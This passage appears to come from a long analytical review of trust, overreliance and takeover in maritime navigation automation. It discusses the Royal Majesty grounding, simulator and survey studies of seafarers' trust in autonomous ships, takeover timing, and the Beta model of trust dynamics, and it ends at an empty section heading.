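The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 and ran aground near Nantucket late the following evening, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board were injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to the antenna cable of the satellite navigation (GPS) receiver, which separated about an hour after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed without allowing for wind or current, and nobody noticed for more than 34 hours.

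The only signs of the switch were a one-second series of chirps and the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a display about three inches high. The autopilot was not programmed to recognise the change and kept steering by the false positions. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but took the coordinates from the same receiver. They also relied on an alarm designed to sound if the receiver's position differed from the autopilot's own dead reckoning by more than 200 metres. Once both were working from the same compass and speed readings, the two positions could not differ. The alarm was a backup to the status display, but the officers had come to treat it as the main indicator. The NTSB calls this "primary/backup inversion", a term from Wiener and Curry's 1980 work on flight decks.

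On the last evening, two officers had chances to discover the error. The chief officer was expecting a buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and at about 18:45 he saw a radar target at the right time, bearing and distance. He couldn't confirm it by eye because of glare from the setting sun. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck well to the west of the lanes.

The second officer relieved him at 20:00 and never found the next buoy, but told the master that he had seen it. He later explained that the GPS had shown the ship on track and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. Lookouts reported high red lights, which were on Nantucket, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action. His radar was set to a six-mile range, and a twelve-mile range would have shown him the island.

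"Overreliance" plainly describes the outcome, but calling it the cause requires evidence other than the grounding itself, and there is some. Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system on the same bridge, gave the correct position at the site of the grounding, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking it against the GPS. The shallow-water alarm was set to zero, the harbour setting, instead of the usual three metres, and no one noticed during the voyage. An inspector could have found these signs of complacent monitoring just as easily if the ship had reached Boston safely.

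The second officer's conduct fits automation bias better, because he trusted the display over contrary evidence from his lookouts. The chief officer did compare the display with the radar, but by bad luck the radar showed what he expected, and his fault was to accept this weak confirmation. Everyone on the bridge had lost situation awareness, in the sense that they were wrong about the ship's position by 17 miles, but this describes the accident without explaining it.

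According to the NTSB, the officers may have believed that three and a half years of reliable GPS had made a second source of position unnecessary. Given that record, the chance of a failure during any one watch was far below any sensible threshold for taking over. But looking at the Loran-C takes seconds, and a check is worth making whenever the probability of an error, multiplied by the loss the check would prevent, outweighs the time and effort of checking. For such a quick check, even a very low probability is enough, so the officers could have been wrong not to check the GPS even if they were right to trust it almost completely.

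The officers on the *Royal Majesty* received no alert like the one the system gave in Storfjorden. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* distinguishes a handover, in which the automation detects a critical event and passes control to the operator, from a takeover, in which the operator has to detect the event. Complacency is especially dangerous in a takeover, because an operator who has learnt to wait for alerts is less likely to notice an encounter that doesn't trigger one.

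### Automatic steering and workload

A single accident can't show whether officers would have known more about their surroundings if they had steered by hand. Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues studied this question in a pilot experiment, reported in *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload*. Sixteen students in Berlin with no nautical training took a simulated 75-metre coaster through a Danish fjord, once with a joystick and once on autopilot. Half had a few simple extra tasks, such as cancelling an alarm. The others had more tasks, some harder, such as remembering a four-digit number for a minute.

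Three times on each route, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the screen and asked questions. The questions followed a well-known division of situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next.

Participants knew less about their situation on autopilot than when steering by hand, and less with many extra tasks than with few. The two effects added up, so participants knew least when they were on autopilot with many extra tasks. The researchers found no sign that autopilot softened the effect of the extra tasks by freeing attention, as they had thought it might. With eight people in each workload group, though, they could easily have missed a moderate effect of that kind.

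The loss was greatest in projection, which an operator needs to judge a plan. However, the two projection questions were about the distance to the next turning point on the route and the change of course to make there. People need these facts when steering by hand but not on autopilot, so the result may show only that people don't keep track of information they don't need.

A more worrying result for collision avoidance is that, on autopilot, the participants were worse at saying how many vessels were close by, although the display marked these in bright red. They were slightly better at describing the buildings on shore, which suggests that their attention had wandered rather than simply faded. Nobody in the experiment had to take control, so it is unclear whether a loss of awareness this size would lead to missed interventions.

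### Advice from a collision-avoidance system

When the system only gives advice, the navigator stays involved in steering but may still let the advice replace their own judgement. *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022) describes trials in Gothenburg of one such system, Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), which the Finnish company Wärtsilä developed. AIM proposes a change of course or speed, assuming that all other ships will keep theirs.

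Nineteen Swedish navigators, seven of them final-year students, took part in groups of three. Each navigator controlled a ship that encountered the other two, and had the system's advice in only some runs. Before each run, the navigators recorded what they intended to do. In 40 of 55 cases, the plan broadly matched the system's main suggestion. For the runs with advice, the researchers compared the plans, suggestions and actual tracks. They concluded that the advice had probably influenced the navigator in 11 runs, possibly in 2, and not in 16.

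Eleven of 29 runs is a sizeable share, but it isn't a rate of overreliance, because no expert panel judged whether each suggestion was good. A navigator who drops a poor plan for a better suggestion is using the system well. Navigators also adapt their plans when other ships surprise them, so some of the eleven might have made the same manoeuvre without advice. The count is also a little puzzling. Runs in which the navigator's plan already matched the suggestion should have counted as inconclusive, but only two runs were counted that way, even though most plans matched.

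One suggestion shows how hard it would have been to judge them. A ship was overtaking a slower one, with land to starboard, while a third ship approached head-on from 12 nautical miles away. The system advised a turn to port. Under Rule 14 of the COLREGs, two ships meeting head-on should both turn to starboard, and only one navigator had considered going to port. Weber and colleagues think the turn might still count as good seamanship, given the distance and the nearby land. But the system on the approaching ship was advising its navigator to turn to starboard, and if both ships had followed the advice, they could have created a new crossing situation. Experts could therefore disagree about whether a navigator who rejected the turn was ignoring good advice or avoiding bad advice.

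Some navigators misread the advice. On ships that were supposed to hold their course, the system still showed a manoeuvre to use as a last resort if the other ships failed to give way, which confused several people. Others mistook a full-circle turn, intended for emergencies, for an ordinary option. A navigator who accepts or rejects a suggestion after such a misunderstanding may still have a reasonable level of trust in the system.

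In interviews, the navigators said they checked the system against their own plan and felt reassured when the two agreed. They tended to dismiss the system quickly if an early suggestion conflicted with their plan, but were more tolerant of later conflicts if the first suggestions agreed. This check is only as reliable as the navigator's plan, and these navigators wrongly predicted what another ship would do in 42 of 109 cases. Few of the wrong predictions disrupted their own manoeuvres, since small corrections were usually enough, but a supervisor who rejects the system's sound plan because of a wrong prediction takes over needlessly.

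In *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) asked participants beforehand about their attitude to automated decision support. Fifteen were positive or very positive, four were neutral, and none were negative. A more sceptical group might have followed less of the system's advice.

### How long a safe takeover takes

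The best evidence on how long an experienced navigator needs to understand an unfamiliar situation comes from a survey. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. A captain in that position has much in common with a remote operator answering an alert, having not followed the last hour and not knowing how urgent the problem is. Their average answers, in minutes, were:

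| Occasion | Time to reach the bridge and understand the situation | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Routine calls | 6.1 | not asked |
| Emergency calls | 2.9 | not asked |
| Most recent emergency call | 3.2 | 10.3 |
| Most stressful emergency call | 3.1 | 8.1 |

The captains' estimates for emergencies went as high as 10 minutes. Nine of them said five minutes, in which a ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

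These are recollections, and they include the walk to the bridge, which an operator already at a console would not make. On the other hand, the captains had an officer to brief them, while a remote operator supervising a crewless ship has alarms and displays but no officer on board. Of the 37 captains who described their most stressful call, 27 considered the officer's handover effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms.

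In the earlier ferry example, a container ship that slows down after three minutes passes at 0.58 nautical miles, slightly closer than if it had kept its speed.

Experimenters often allow much less time. The officers in Storfjorden had one to two minutes. In *Human factor influences*, 32 gamers and navigators had 20 or 60 seconds to act after monitoring passively for 5 or 30 minutes. According to studies that Wróbel and colleagues cite, a safe takeover takes around 20 seconds or more when the operator is already in the control room.

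The spread comes partly from differences in what researchers count as a takeover. An operator can take the controls quickly, as the fastest officer in Storfjorden did 15 seconds after the alert, but needs longer to understand the traffic. The two officers who caused close-quarters situations never understood it. The time to first action is therefore a minimum for a safe takeover, and the operator may need far longer.

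Driving research suggests that warning times should not be based on the average response. The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* reports on an experiment with 26 drivers in simulated motorway traffic at 70 miles per hour. Their response times varied widely, and those who had been doing something else took longer. Professor Stanton, one of the researchers, argued that designers should allow for the full range of drivers, not just the typical one. His argument also applies to ships, although the measured times don't, because car drivers react within a much shorter span than ship operators. A warning timed for the average operator comes too late for many of the others, and probably for most operators who are busy with another ship.

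Time also affects when a takeover is worthwhile. The earlier threshold assumes that a takeover always works. If it succeeds with probability s, the threshold becomes C_F / (C_F + s × C_M). If a missed error is 50 times as bad as a needless takeover, the threshold is 2% when a takeover always works and 9% when it works one time in five. Operators who take longer to understand the traffic are less likely to succeed, so they need to be surer that the plan is bad before they step in. Some late decisions to leave a doubtful plan alone may therefore be reasonable, even though they count as overreliance if the plan turns out to be bad.

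Lack of practice could make takeovers slower still. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe expects that one operator will oversee several ships on long ocean passages, seldom need to intervene once the automation is mature, and lose skills and "ship sense" as a result. The captains in the survey had built their skills at sea, so an operator who hasn't handled an encounter in months may need longer than their three minutes.

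## How a ship's manoeuvres change trust within one encounter

An operator who lets a plan run learns more about the system as the ship carries it out. A turn in the expected direction at the expected moment is reassuring, while a turn the other way raises doubts even if the ships pass safely. In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance*, Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) asked seafarers to rate their trust at successive stages of a crossing encounter, and varied how the autonomous ship got out of the way.

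### One crossing, four turns

The 26 participants were four captains, eight first officers, eight second officers, two third officers and four pilots. Half had more than eight years' experience. They watched a simulated 225-metre bulk carrier heading east across open water at 10.5 knots while a 190-metre container ship approached from the south, holding its course and a speed of 12 knots throughout. The container ship was to starboard, so the bulk carrier had to give way.

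The researchers told everyone that the bulk carrier was autonomous. In fact, an experienced ship operator was steering it behind the scenes, following a script. Researchers often call this a Wizard of Oz experiment. The hidden operator made four different manoeuvres:

| Manoeuvre | Distance between the ships when the turn began | Time left if neither ship turned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard turn to starboard | 1 nautical mile | 3.8 minutes |
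| Turn to port, against the rules | 1 nautical mile | 3.8 minutes |
| Early turn to starboard | 2 nautical miles | 7.5 minutes |
| Last-moment turn to starboard | 0.5 nautical miles | 1.9 minutes |

The times are calculated from the two speeds, assuming the ships were on a collision course. Half a mile is only about four lengths of the bulk carrier, but all four turns avoided a collision. Participants first watched the two turns that began at one mile, some starting with the starboard turn and others with the port turn. After a break they watched the early and last-moment turns, again in either order.

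After each run, participants looked back and rated their trust from 1 to 7 at five stages: the start, routine navigation, the decision on how to avoid the other ship, the manoeuvre itself, and the end. They also answered five questions about the run as a whole, on the same scale:

- Dependability: how far could they count on the ship to avoid collisions in this scenario?
- Predictability: how predictable was its behaviour by standard maritime practice?
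- Anthropomorphism: how closely did it behave like a well-trained human operator?
- Faith: how far did they believe it could cope with all collision situations?
- Safety: how unsafe did they feel during the whole process?

### A small fall and large personal differences

Average trust was between 3.62 and 3.94 at every stage, just below the middle of the scale. It rose slightly during routine navigation, fell when the ship decided on a manoeuvre, stayed low while the ship carried it out, and partly recovered at the end. Ratings for the decision and the manoeuvre were significantly lower than those for the two earlier stages (p-values from 0.01 to 0.036). Song and colleagues call the fall sharp, but the highest and lowest averages are only 0.32 points apart. The standard deviation at each stage was about 1.5 points, so participants differed from one another far more than the average changed.

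Participants rated runs with the standard starboard turn higher than runs with the port turn (p < 0.001).

To separate these influences, the researchers used a linear mixed model, which treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + effects of stage, manoeuvre and background + personal offset + remainder

The effects in the middle, called fixed effects, are the same for everyone in a given category. The personal offset accounts for one participant giving higher ratings than another throughout. The fixed effects explained 33.8% of the variance in ratings, and adding the personal offsets raised this to 77.1%. Stable differences between people therefore account for about 43%, more than all the fixed effects together. Some participants who gave higher ratings may have trusted the ship more, and others may have used the scale more generously.

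The fixed effects behind the 33.8% include participants' age, rank, experience and the type of ship they were used to, so the figure is not the share due to the ship's behaviour alone. With so many background categories and only 26 people, chance differences between individuals can appear in the model as effects of background.

The results for particular backgrounds are fragile for the same reason. Participants with less than five years' experience gave fairly high, steady trust ratings, while the ratings of those with more than eight years started lower and gradually fell. That would fit the idea that confident navigators are slower to trust automation, but the less experienced group had only five participants. The model's strongest interaction was between age and stage, with trust falling most among people under 30. The youngest participant was 29, so everyone in this group was 29, and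 there may have been only one person in it.

### Did trust fall because of the turn?

The researchers found no sign that the way trust changed over the stages of an encounter depended on the ship's manoeuvre (p = 0.725 for the interaction between stage and manoeuvre). These changes differed between manoeuvres by no more than chance alone would typically produce. The result therefore doesn't support the obvious explanation that participants lost trust at the moment they saw the ship turn the wrong way. If they had, trust should have fallen further at the decision stage in the port-turn runs than in the others.

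The remaining findings are a small dip in trust around the time of the manoeuvre, averaged over all four kinds of run, and lower trust ratings overall for the port-turn runs. The dip may be a response to the greater danger as two large ships approach each other, however well one of them is steered.

Participants rated the stages after seeing how the run ended, which may explain the missing interaction. The runs were identical until the bulk carrier turned, so the direction of the turn can't have affected anyone's trust during routine navigation. But someone who has just watched a ship turn the wrong way may remember having had doubts all along and rate the early stages lower too. Ratings for the decision and the manoeuvre also correlated at 0.90, which suggests that participants hardly distinguished the two. With 26 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest interaction. Either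 way, it is better evidence of how seafarers judge a whole encounter than of when their trust changes.

Participants also had no controls, so they could not check an instrument and then take over. Song and colleagues associate lower trust with more frequent manual checks, but this experiment could not test whether a drop in rating from 4 to 3 would make a remote operator intervene, look at the radar again, or do nothing. No run ended in a collision, so the ratings do not measure how trust changes when the ship's decision turns out badly.

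Two details of the method are unclear. The paper describes a full ship simulator with radar and electronic charts, but also refers to simulator videos embedded in an online questionnaire. Watching a video is less like standing on a bridge than using a full simulator is, though it may be closer to looking at a screen on shore. The table of experimental groups lists two groups of 20 in each phase, or 40 people rather than 26. The table is probably wrong, because the percentages given for rank and experience all fit 26. This leaves the number of people who watched the manoeuvres in each order unknown. The researchers found no significant effect of order, but with groups this small, they would probably have detected only a large one.

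### The evidence on timing is weaker

According to the paper's abstract, turning too early or at the last moment reduced trust. Average trust ratings were lower for both, but the only significant difference the paper reports between particular manoeuvres is between the port turn and the standard starboard turn. It gives no p-value for the early or last-moment turn.

The order of the runs is also a problem, because everyone saw the early and last-moment turns in the second half of the session, after watching the same "system" turn to port. Lower ratings in the second half could be a lasting effect of the port turn. Randomising all four manoeuvres together would have prevented this.

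The label "early" is also debatable. Experienced mariners helped to set the distances, but Rule 16 calls for early action, and a turn at two miles, seven and a half minutes before a possible collision, arguably meets that better than the "standard" turn at one mile. If seafarers do trust a ship less when it gives way in good time, its designers would have to choose between reassuring the operator and leaving a larger safety margin. However, a single experiment with no significant result on this point gives them little reason to delay the turn.

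### Competence, safety and one awkward question

The researchers also used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people answer in similar ways. Dependability, predictability, anthropomorphism and faith formed one group, which they named "system competence". Safety was separate, and they named it "situational safety". They concluded that seafarers judge an autonomous ship in two separate ways.

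The wording of the safety question may also explain this result. It asked how *unsafe* participants felt, so a high score was bad, whereas a high score on the other four questions was good. People answering quickly tend to miss such reversals, and a few wrong answers are enough to weaken a question's correlation with the rest. The second factor accounted for 20.6% of the variance in the five answers. One question out of five contributes 20% by itself, so this factor is little more than the safety question.

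Song and colleagues suggest instead that participants took safety for granted in a controlled experiment, which would explain why their safety answers were mostly unrelated to their trust at each stage. Both explanations are possible. Asking several questions about safety, some worded positively and some negatively, would help decide between them.

### A network that predicts trust

The researchers then built a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. Theirs works in this order:

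1. Age, experience and usual type of ship determine the probability that initial trust is low (a rating of 1 or 2), medium (3 to 5) or high (6 or 7).
2. Initial trust determines the probabilities for trust during routine navigation.
3. Trust during routine navigation, together with the direction and timing of the turn, determines the probabilities for trust at the decision stage.
4. Trust at the decision stage determines the probabilities for trust during the manoeuvre.
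5. Trust during the manoeuvre, together with system competence and situational safety, determines the probabilities for final trust.

If T₁ to T₅ are the five stages, the chain for a given observer and encounter is

P(T₁, …, T₅) = P(T₁ | background) × P(T₂ | T₁) × P(T₃ | T₂, direction, timing) × P(T₄ | T₃) × P(T₅ | T₄, competence, safety)

This is a Markov assumption that earlier stages don't affect the prediction once the previous stage is known. Suppose one observer starts with high trust and another with low trust, and both reach medium trust during routine navigation. The network then makes the same prediction for both. The mixed model suggests that this is wrong, because each person's offset persists through the whole encounter. The observer who started with high trust is probably a generous rater and more likely to end with high trust.

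To predict the effect of a manoeuvre, the user sets its direction and timing, and the software calculates the probability of each trust level from the tables. For the port turn, the network gives a 33% chance of low trust during the manoeuvre and 27% at the end, both the highest among the four manoeuvres. The standard starboard turn has the highest chance of high trust during the manoeuvre, at 28%. The early turn is the most likely to produce medium trust, at 60% during the manoeuvre and 64% at the end. Medium trust is the most likely outcome for every manoeuvre, which is unsurprising because the category covers three of the seven points on the scale and the averages fall inside it.

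The researchers took the proportions for age and ship type from industry statistics and asked experts how common each kind of turn is. Most of the other probabilities came from the participants' own ratings, which are too few to fill the network's tables. Three age bands, three levels of experience and three types of ship make 27 combinations, but there were only 26 participants. The table for the decision stage has 18 combinations of earlier trust, direction and timing, and six of them involve an early or last-moment port turn, which no participant watched. For the manoeuvres that participants did see, the network's results largely repeat the survey ratings. The paper reports no test of the network on people whose ratings weren't used to build it.

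In a sensitivity analysis, which varies the network's probabilities and records how much the result changes, high system competence contributed most to high final trust. Song and colleagues conclude that designers should prioritise competence. Improving competence is sensible, but the finding is partly circular because one of the questions behind the competence score is how far the participant can count on the ship, which is close to asking about trust again.

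### Should a successful turn against the rules reduce trust?

Participants trusted the bulk carrier less even though the port turn avoided the container ship. Whether that is good calibration depends on how much operators can infer about the system from one safe passage.

They were probably right. The turn worked partly because the script kept the container ship on a steady course. A real crew, seeing a bulk carrier turn the wrong way a mile off, might have manoeuvred too, and the two actions could have conflicted. A safe outcome is also weak evidence of competence, because even a poor system avoids a collision most of the time. A turn in the wrong direction can be much stronger evidence of a fault. Suppose one system in ten is faulty, and that a faulty system collides in 1% of crossings and a sound one in 0.1%. After one safe crossing, the probability that the system is faulty falls only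 from 10% to 9.9%. Now suppose a faulty system turns to port in 20% of crossings like this one and a sound system in 1%. One port turn raises the probability to 69%.

However, a sound system may have a good reason to turn to port, such as shallow water or a third ship to starboard, and Rule 15 does not forbid port turns outright. If sound systems turn to port in 5% of such crossings, the probability of a fault after one port turn is 31% rather than 69%. If they do so as often as faulty systems, the turn does not change the probability of a fault. The system may also have detected something that the operator has not, and an operator who distrusts every unconventional manoeuvre would then override it when it has better information.

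The experiment had only open water and one other ship, so a good reason for turning to port is hard to imagine, and some loss of trust was reasonable. There is no way to tell whether participants lost the right amount, because the "system" was a person following a script and had no true error rate to compare with their ratings. Participants should also have lost trust only in how the ship chooses manoeuvres in crossings, but a single trust rating can't show whether they did.

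The participants may have been reacting to how long the ships would stay close together rather than to the rules. A turn to port swings the bulk carrier towards the container ship's heading, and because their speeds differ by only 1.5 knots, the two could run close together for some time. A seafarer might dislike that even if no rule discouraged it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare a port turn and a starboard turn that keep the ships the same distance apart for the same length of time.

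### Rating trust while the encounter unfolds

Live ratings would show when trust changes. The runs are identical until the ship turns, so the ratings should agree up to that point and then diverge if the turn affects trust. If trust falls equally in every run as the ships approach each other, danger is the more likely cause.

Driving research shows one way to collect trust ratings during an encounter. In the simulator experiment in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021), participants periodically recorded their trust with buttons on the steering wheel. The car sounded an alarm when it approached a pedestrian, an obstacle or a truck, and participants could take over at any time. Researchers can then compare a driver's trust just before an incident with what the driver did. Ship encounters last minutes rather than seconds, so operators have more time to record their trust.

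In *Trust in automation (TiA)*, Poornikoo, Gyldensten and colleagues (2024) had 30 people supervise autonomous ships. Song and colleagues contrast that study's real-time measurement of trust with their own questionnaires. The study tested the effect of malfunctions, not of turns that follow or break the rules.

Several later maritime studies still asked for opinions after the event. Baldvinsson (2025), in *Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems*, tracked the eye movements of seven experienced navigators during simulated encounters with another ship, but asked about trust in interviews afterwards. All seven thought the other ship was breaking the rules, and low trust in it was widespread. This agrees with the result for the port turn, but the navigators had to avoid the ship rather than supervise it. For *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), five people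 overrode a real autonomous vessel during a sea trial and discussed trust in interviews. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) used a questionnaire to gather four mariners' views on explanations of a ship's manoeuvres, and *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) surveyed seafarers about two collision-avoidance tasks.

A project coordinated from Espoo, Finland, plans to have maritime officers and technically trained people from outside shipping supervise an autonomous passage in a bridge simulator, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. The system will make one deliberately flawed decision, and the researchers will study how participants detect and override it. Because each person will face only one flawed decision, the researchers can estimate what share of each group catches the error, but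 not how reliably any individual would do so.

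## How reputation and track record change trust

Remote operators form an opinion of autonomous ships before they supervise one. They hear about these ships from instructors, colleagues and the news, and many have spent years working with autopilots. Each encounter they then watch can raise or lower their trust.

### What seafarers expect

Few seafarers have encountered an autonomous ship, so surveys of their opinions mostly measure the ships' reputation. In the largest survey, held in Norway in 2023, the belief that autonomous vessels and more automation will improve safety scored lowest of 13 topics, according to the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Results of the survey on maritime safety*.

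Norwegian SciTech News' *Proud seafarers have strong doubts about the safety of autonomous ships* reports a sample of more than 8,000 bridge officers, which seems to be a mistake. Aalberg's *Increased autonomy of maritime transport* reports about 6,900 seafarers of all ranks, including 2,016 bridge officers. The authority's percentages also imply a total of about 7,000.

Aalberg, who analysed the answers for his doctorate, found that bridge officers trusted the automated systems they already had, with an average score of 4.08 out of 5. Trust in increased autonomy averaged only 2.19 among seafarers of all ranks. However, for the first score people were asked whether they could rely on their equipment, and for the second whether autonomous ships and more automation would make seafaring safer. Someone who expects autonomous ships to be exactly as safe as crewed ones should disagree that they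 would make seafaring safer.

Aalberg found that officers' scores for trust in autonomy were 21% lower for each extra point on a five-point scale of professional commitment, after controlling for age, experience, ship type and several other factors. But commitment averaged 4.67, and about half the respondents gave the highest possible answers on pride, so the 21% figure mostly comes from comparing very committed officers with extremely committed ones. A single survey also can't show that pride causes the distrust.

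About half the officers (1,009) also commented in their own words. Aalberg and Kongsvik sorted these comments into 12 topics, which Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* presents as 12 reasons for concern. Three are about the technology's reliability, its backup systems, and how it copes with different weather and traffic. Six are about people: human supervision, the ability to override the system, a continued human presence, enough crew, usable systems with proper training, and whether seafarers will stay skilled and alert. The other three are about who will do tasks such as maintenance, how a ship will handle emergencies, and whether the industry will introduce the technology gradually.

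Few of these worries concern the choice of manoeuvre, so an operator could share most of them and still trust the ship's collision avoidance. Some officers feared too much trust rather than too little. One wrote that crews were becoming lazy because "they expect an alarm on absolutely everything".

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* studies a task closer to the operator's. Between December 2025 and April 2026, 166 people opened its online survey and 66 completed it, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. They looked at still images of a simple encounter and a crowded one, decided what to do, and then saw an assistant's recommendation along with the importance it gave to speed and rudder.

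Participants mostly disagreed that the assistant was unreliable or deceptive (median 2 out of 5), but were neutral about positive statements, such as that they could trust it (median 3). Their trust was about the same in both kinds of traffic (p = 0.936). Age and sea experience made no significant difference either, though the groups were small.

The participants also said that the assistant had rarely changed their minds. They had little reason to, because the assistant was always right and most of them had already reached the expected answer, so this doesn't show that they resisted advice. The study also can't show whether they would have noticed bad advice, because the assistant never gave any.

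### What ferry crews do

People can be sceptical of future ships and still rely heavily on the automation they have. Aalberg's field study included nine days aboard highly automated Norwegian car ferries and interviews with 31 seafarers. The ferries' auto-crossing system follows a set route and adjusts course and speed, but it does not avoid other ships, so the navigator has to keep a full lookout. Near the quay, an alarm signals the navigator to take over, and the ferry stops if nobody does.

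The crews had high trust in the system and sometimes relied on it too much. Safety procedures required navigators to take over at any alarm, but in fog some ignored the alarm so that the ferry would stop and hold its position while they studied their surroundings before docking. Aalberg leaves open whether this was unsafe drift from procedure or a skilful adaptation. A researcher who only counted responses to alarms would have recorded overreliance, even though these navigators had a plan and knew what the system would do.

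These crews' experience is consistent with the survey, because they could switch the tool off and still had a captain on the bridge. They were also sceptical about more autonomy. Even when people are asked about the same system they use, their stated trust can be a poor guide to how they use it. In a study of military aviators, USAARL, a US Army medical research laboratory, found that trust questionnaires alone did not adequately predict who would use the automation. The type of task and the aviators' workload had clearer effects on use.

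The ferry crews' trust grew gradually as they used the system and saw it perform adequately. They judged it by whether it did what they would have done. In his doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026), Aalberg concludes that officers' trust depends on whether the system's performance matches their idea of good seamanship.

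That standard affects what an operator counts as a success. Some captains told Aalberg that in certain waters ferries wait for large cruise ships even when the ferry is the stand-on vessel. An autonomous ferry that held its course would be following the rule, but it would look wrong to these captains and might cause danger where everyone expects the local custom. In other cases, an operator may mark down a sound manoeuvre just because it is unfamiliar, so the operator's impression of the system's track record can differ from its logged performance.

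### Feedback between trust and experience

An operator's trust also affects what evidence the operator sees. Someone who distrusts the navigation system may take over early and never learn whether its plan would have worked, so the distrust persists. A more trusting operator lets the plans run and, if the system is good, sees successes that raise trust further.

Poornikoo and colleagues simulated how trust in autonomous ships grows, falls and recovers. They used system dynamics, which models a process as quantities that rise and fall over time and influence one another through feedback loops. In the simulations, the outcome depended heavily on initial trust and on how well the operator's expectations matched the system's performance. An early fault also reduced trust more than an equally serious later one. If real operators behave this way, overselling a system before its first voyage could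 make them distrust it sooner.

To test part of the model, the researchers had 30 people supervise autonomous ships and experience a malfunction. Trust and perceived reliability fell significantly afterwards. The researchers say this validates their model, but it is weak evidence for the feedback loops or for the extra harm done by early faults, because almost any theory of trust predicts a fall after a malfunction. The paper's abstract also reports a decline in participants' "monitoring strategy". If this means they watched the ships less closely after a fault, that is worrying, because they had just learnt that the system needed watching.

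In his doctoral thesis, *Modeling Perspective on Human-Automation Interaction (HAI)* (2024), Poornikoo argues that simulation lets researchers study interactions that would be too dangerous, expensive or impractical to study at sea. But a simulation can only include the causes of trust its builders put in. In *Model evaluation in human factors and ergonomics (HFE) sciences* (2023), Poornikoo and Øvergård found that computational models of trust are easier to test than conceptual ones and predict better, but cover only some of the causes.

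### The Beta model

Guo and Yang's model leaves out nearly everything except successes and failures, which makes it simple enough to work through by hand. It keeps two running totals, *a* for evidence in the system's favour and *b* for evidence against it. Predicted trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

T = a / (a + b)

A success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and a failure adds a different weight to *b*. The model takes its name from the Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on *a* and *b* and whose average is T. Researchers can estimate each person's weights and starting values of *a* and *b* from that person's earlier ratings.

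Suppose an operator starts with *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, each success has a weight of 1, and each failure has a weight of 5:

| Point in time | a | b | Trust (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first encounter | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| After 20 successes | 24 | 1 | 0.96 |
| After one failure | 24 | 6 | 0.80 |
| After 20 more successes | 44 | 6 | 0.88 |
| After 120 more successes | 144 | 6 | 0.96 |

One failure cancels the gain from twenty successes, and it takes 120 further successes to restore trust to 0.96.

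*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) lists three properties of trust that underlie the model. Continuity means trust moves up or down from its previous level as the system succeeds or fails. Negativity bias means failures change trust more than successes do. Stabilisation means an average person's trust settles over repeated interactions with the same system. In the example, the first success raises trust by 0.033 and the twentieth by less than 0.002.

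The starting totals also represent how firmly an operator holds an opinion. An operator who starts with *a* = 40 and *b* = 10 has the same initial trust, 0.80, as one who starts with *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, so a questionnaire before the first watch would not tell them apart. If the first encounter is a failure, trust falls to 0.73 for the first operator and 0.40 for the second.

### Losing trust faster than gaining it

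Experiments in other fields support the negativity bias. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* reports an experiment on automated vehicles' signals to pedestrians. Average trust rose from 4.75 to 5.32 after participants had used a reliable system, then fell to 4.04 after they had experienced malfunctions, a fall more than twice as large as the rise. Biton and colleagues, reviewing work on automation and robots, report that trust tends to recover more slowly than it falls.

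Unequal weights slow recovery, but it would be slow even with equal weights. If a failure in the example had a weight of 1, the same as a success, trust would fall only from 0.96 to 0.92 but would still take 24 successes to recover, because each further success adds little when nearly all the evidence is favourable.

It is less clear whether early failures reduce trust more than late ones. In the Beta model, a failure in the first encounter halves trust, from 0.80 to 0.40, while the same failure after twenty successes reduces it by only a sixth. This agrees with the simulations by Poornikoo and colleagues. However, *How Can I Trust You?* reports a driving-simulator experiment in which trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.629).

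That result is evidence against a large effect of timing, though it doesn't rule out a small one. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from a drop about 19 percentage points smaller after an early failure than after a later one to a drop about 11 points larger. The Beta model in the example predicts a drop 33 points larger, far outside this range, though it would predict a smaller difference with other starting totals and weights.

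In the Beta model, the order of events also does not affect the final level of trust. An operator who sees one failure and then twenty successes finishes with the same totals, and the same trust of 0.80, as one who sees the successes first. Researchers who want to study timing therefore need ratings just before and after the failure, since a questionnaire at the end could miss the effect.

### Is the drop irrational?

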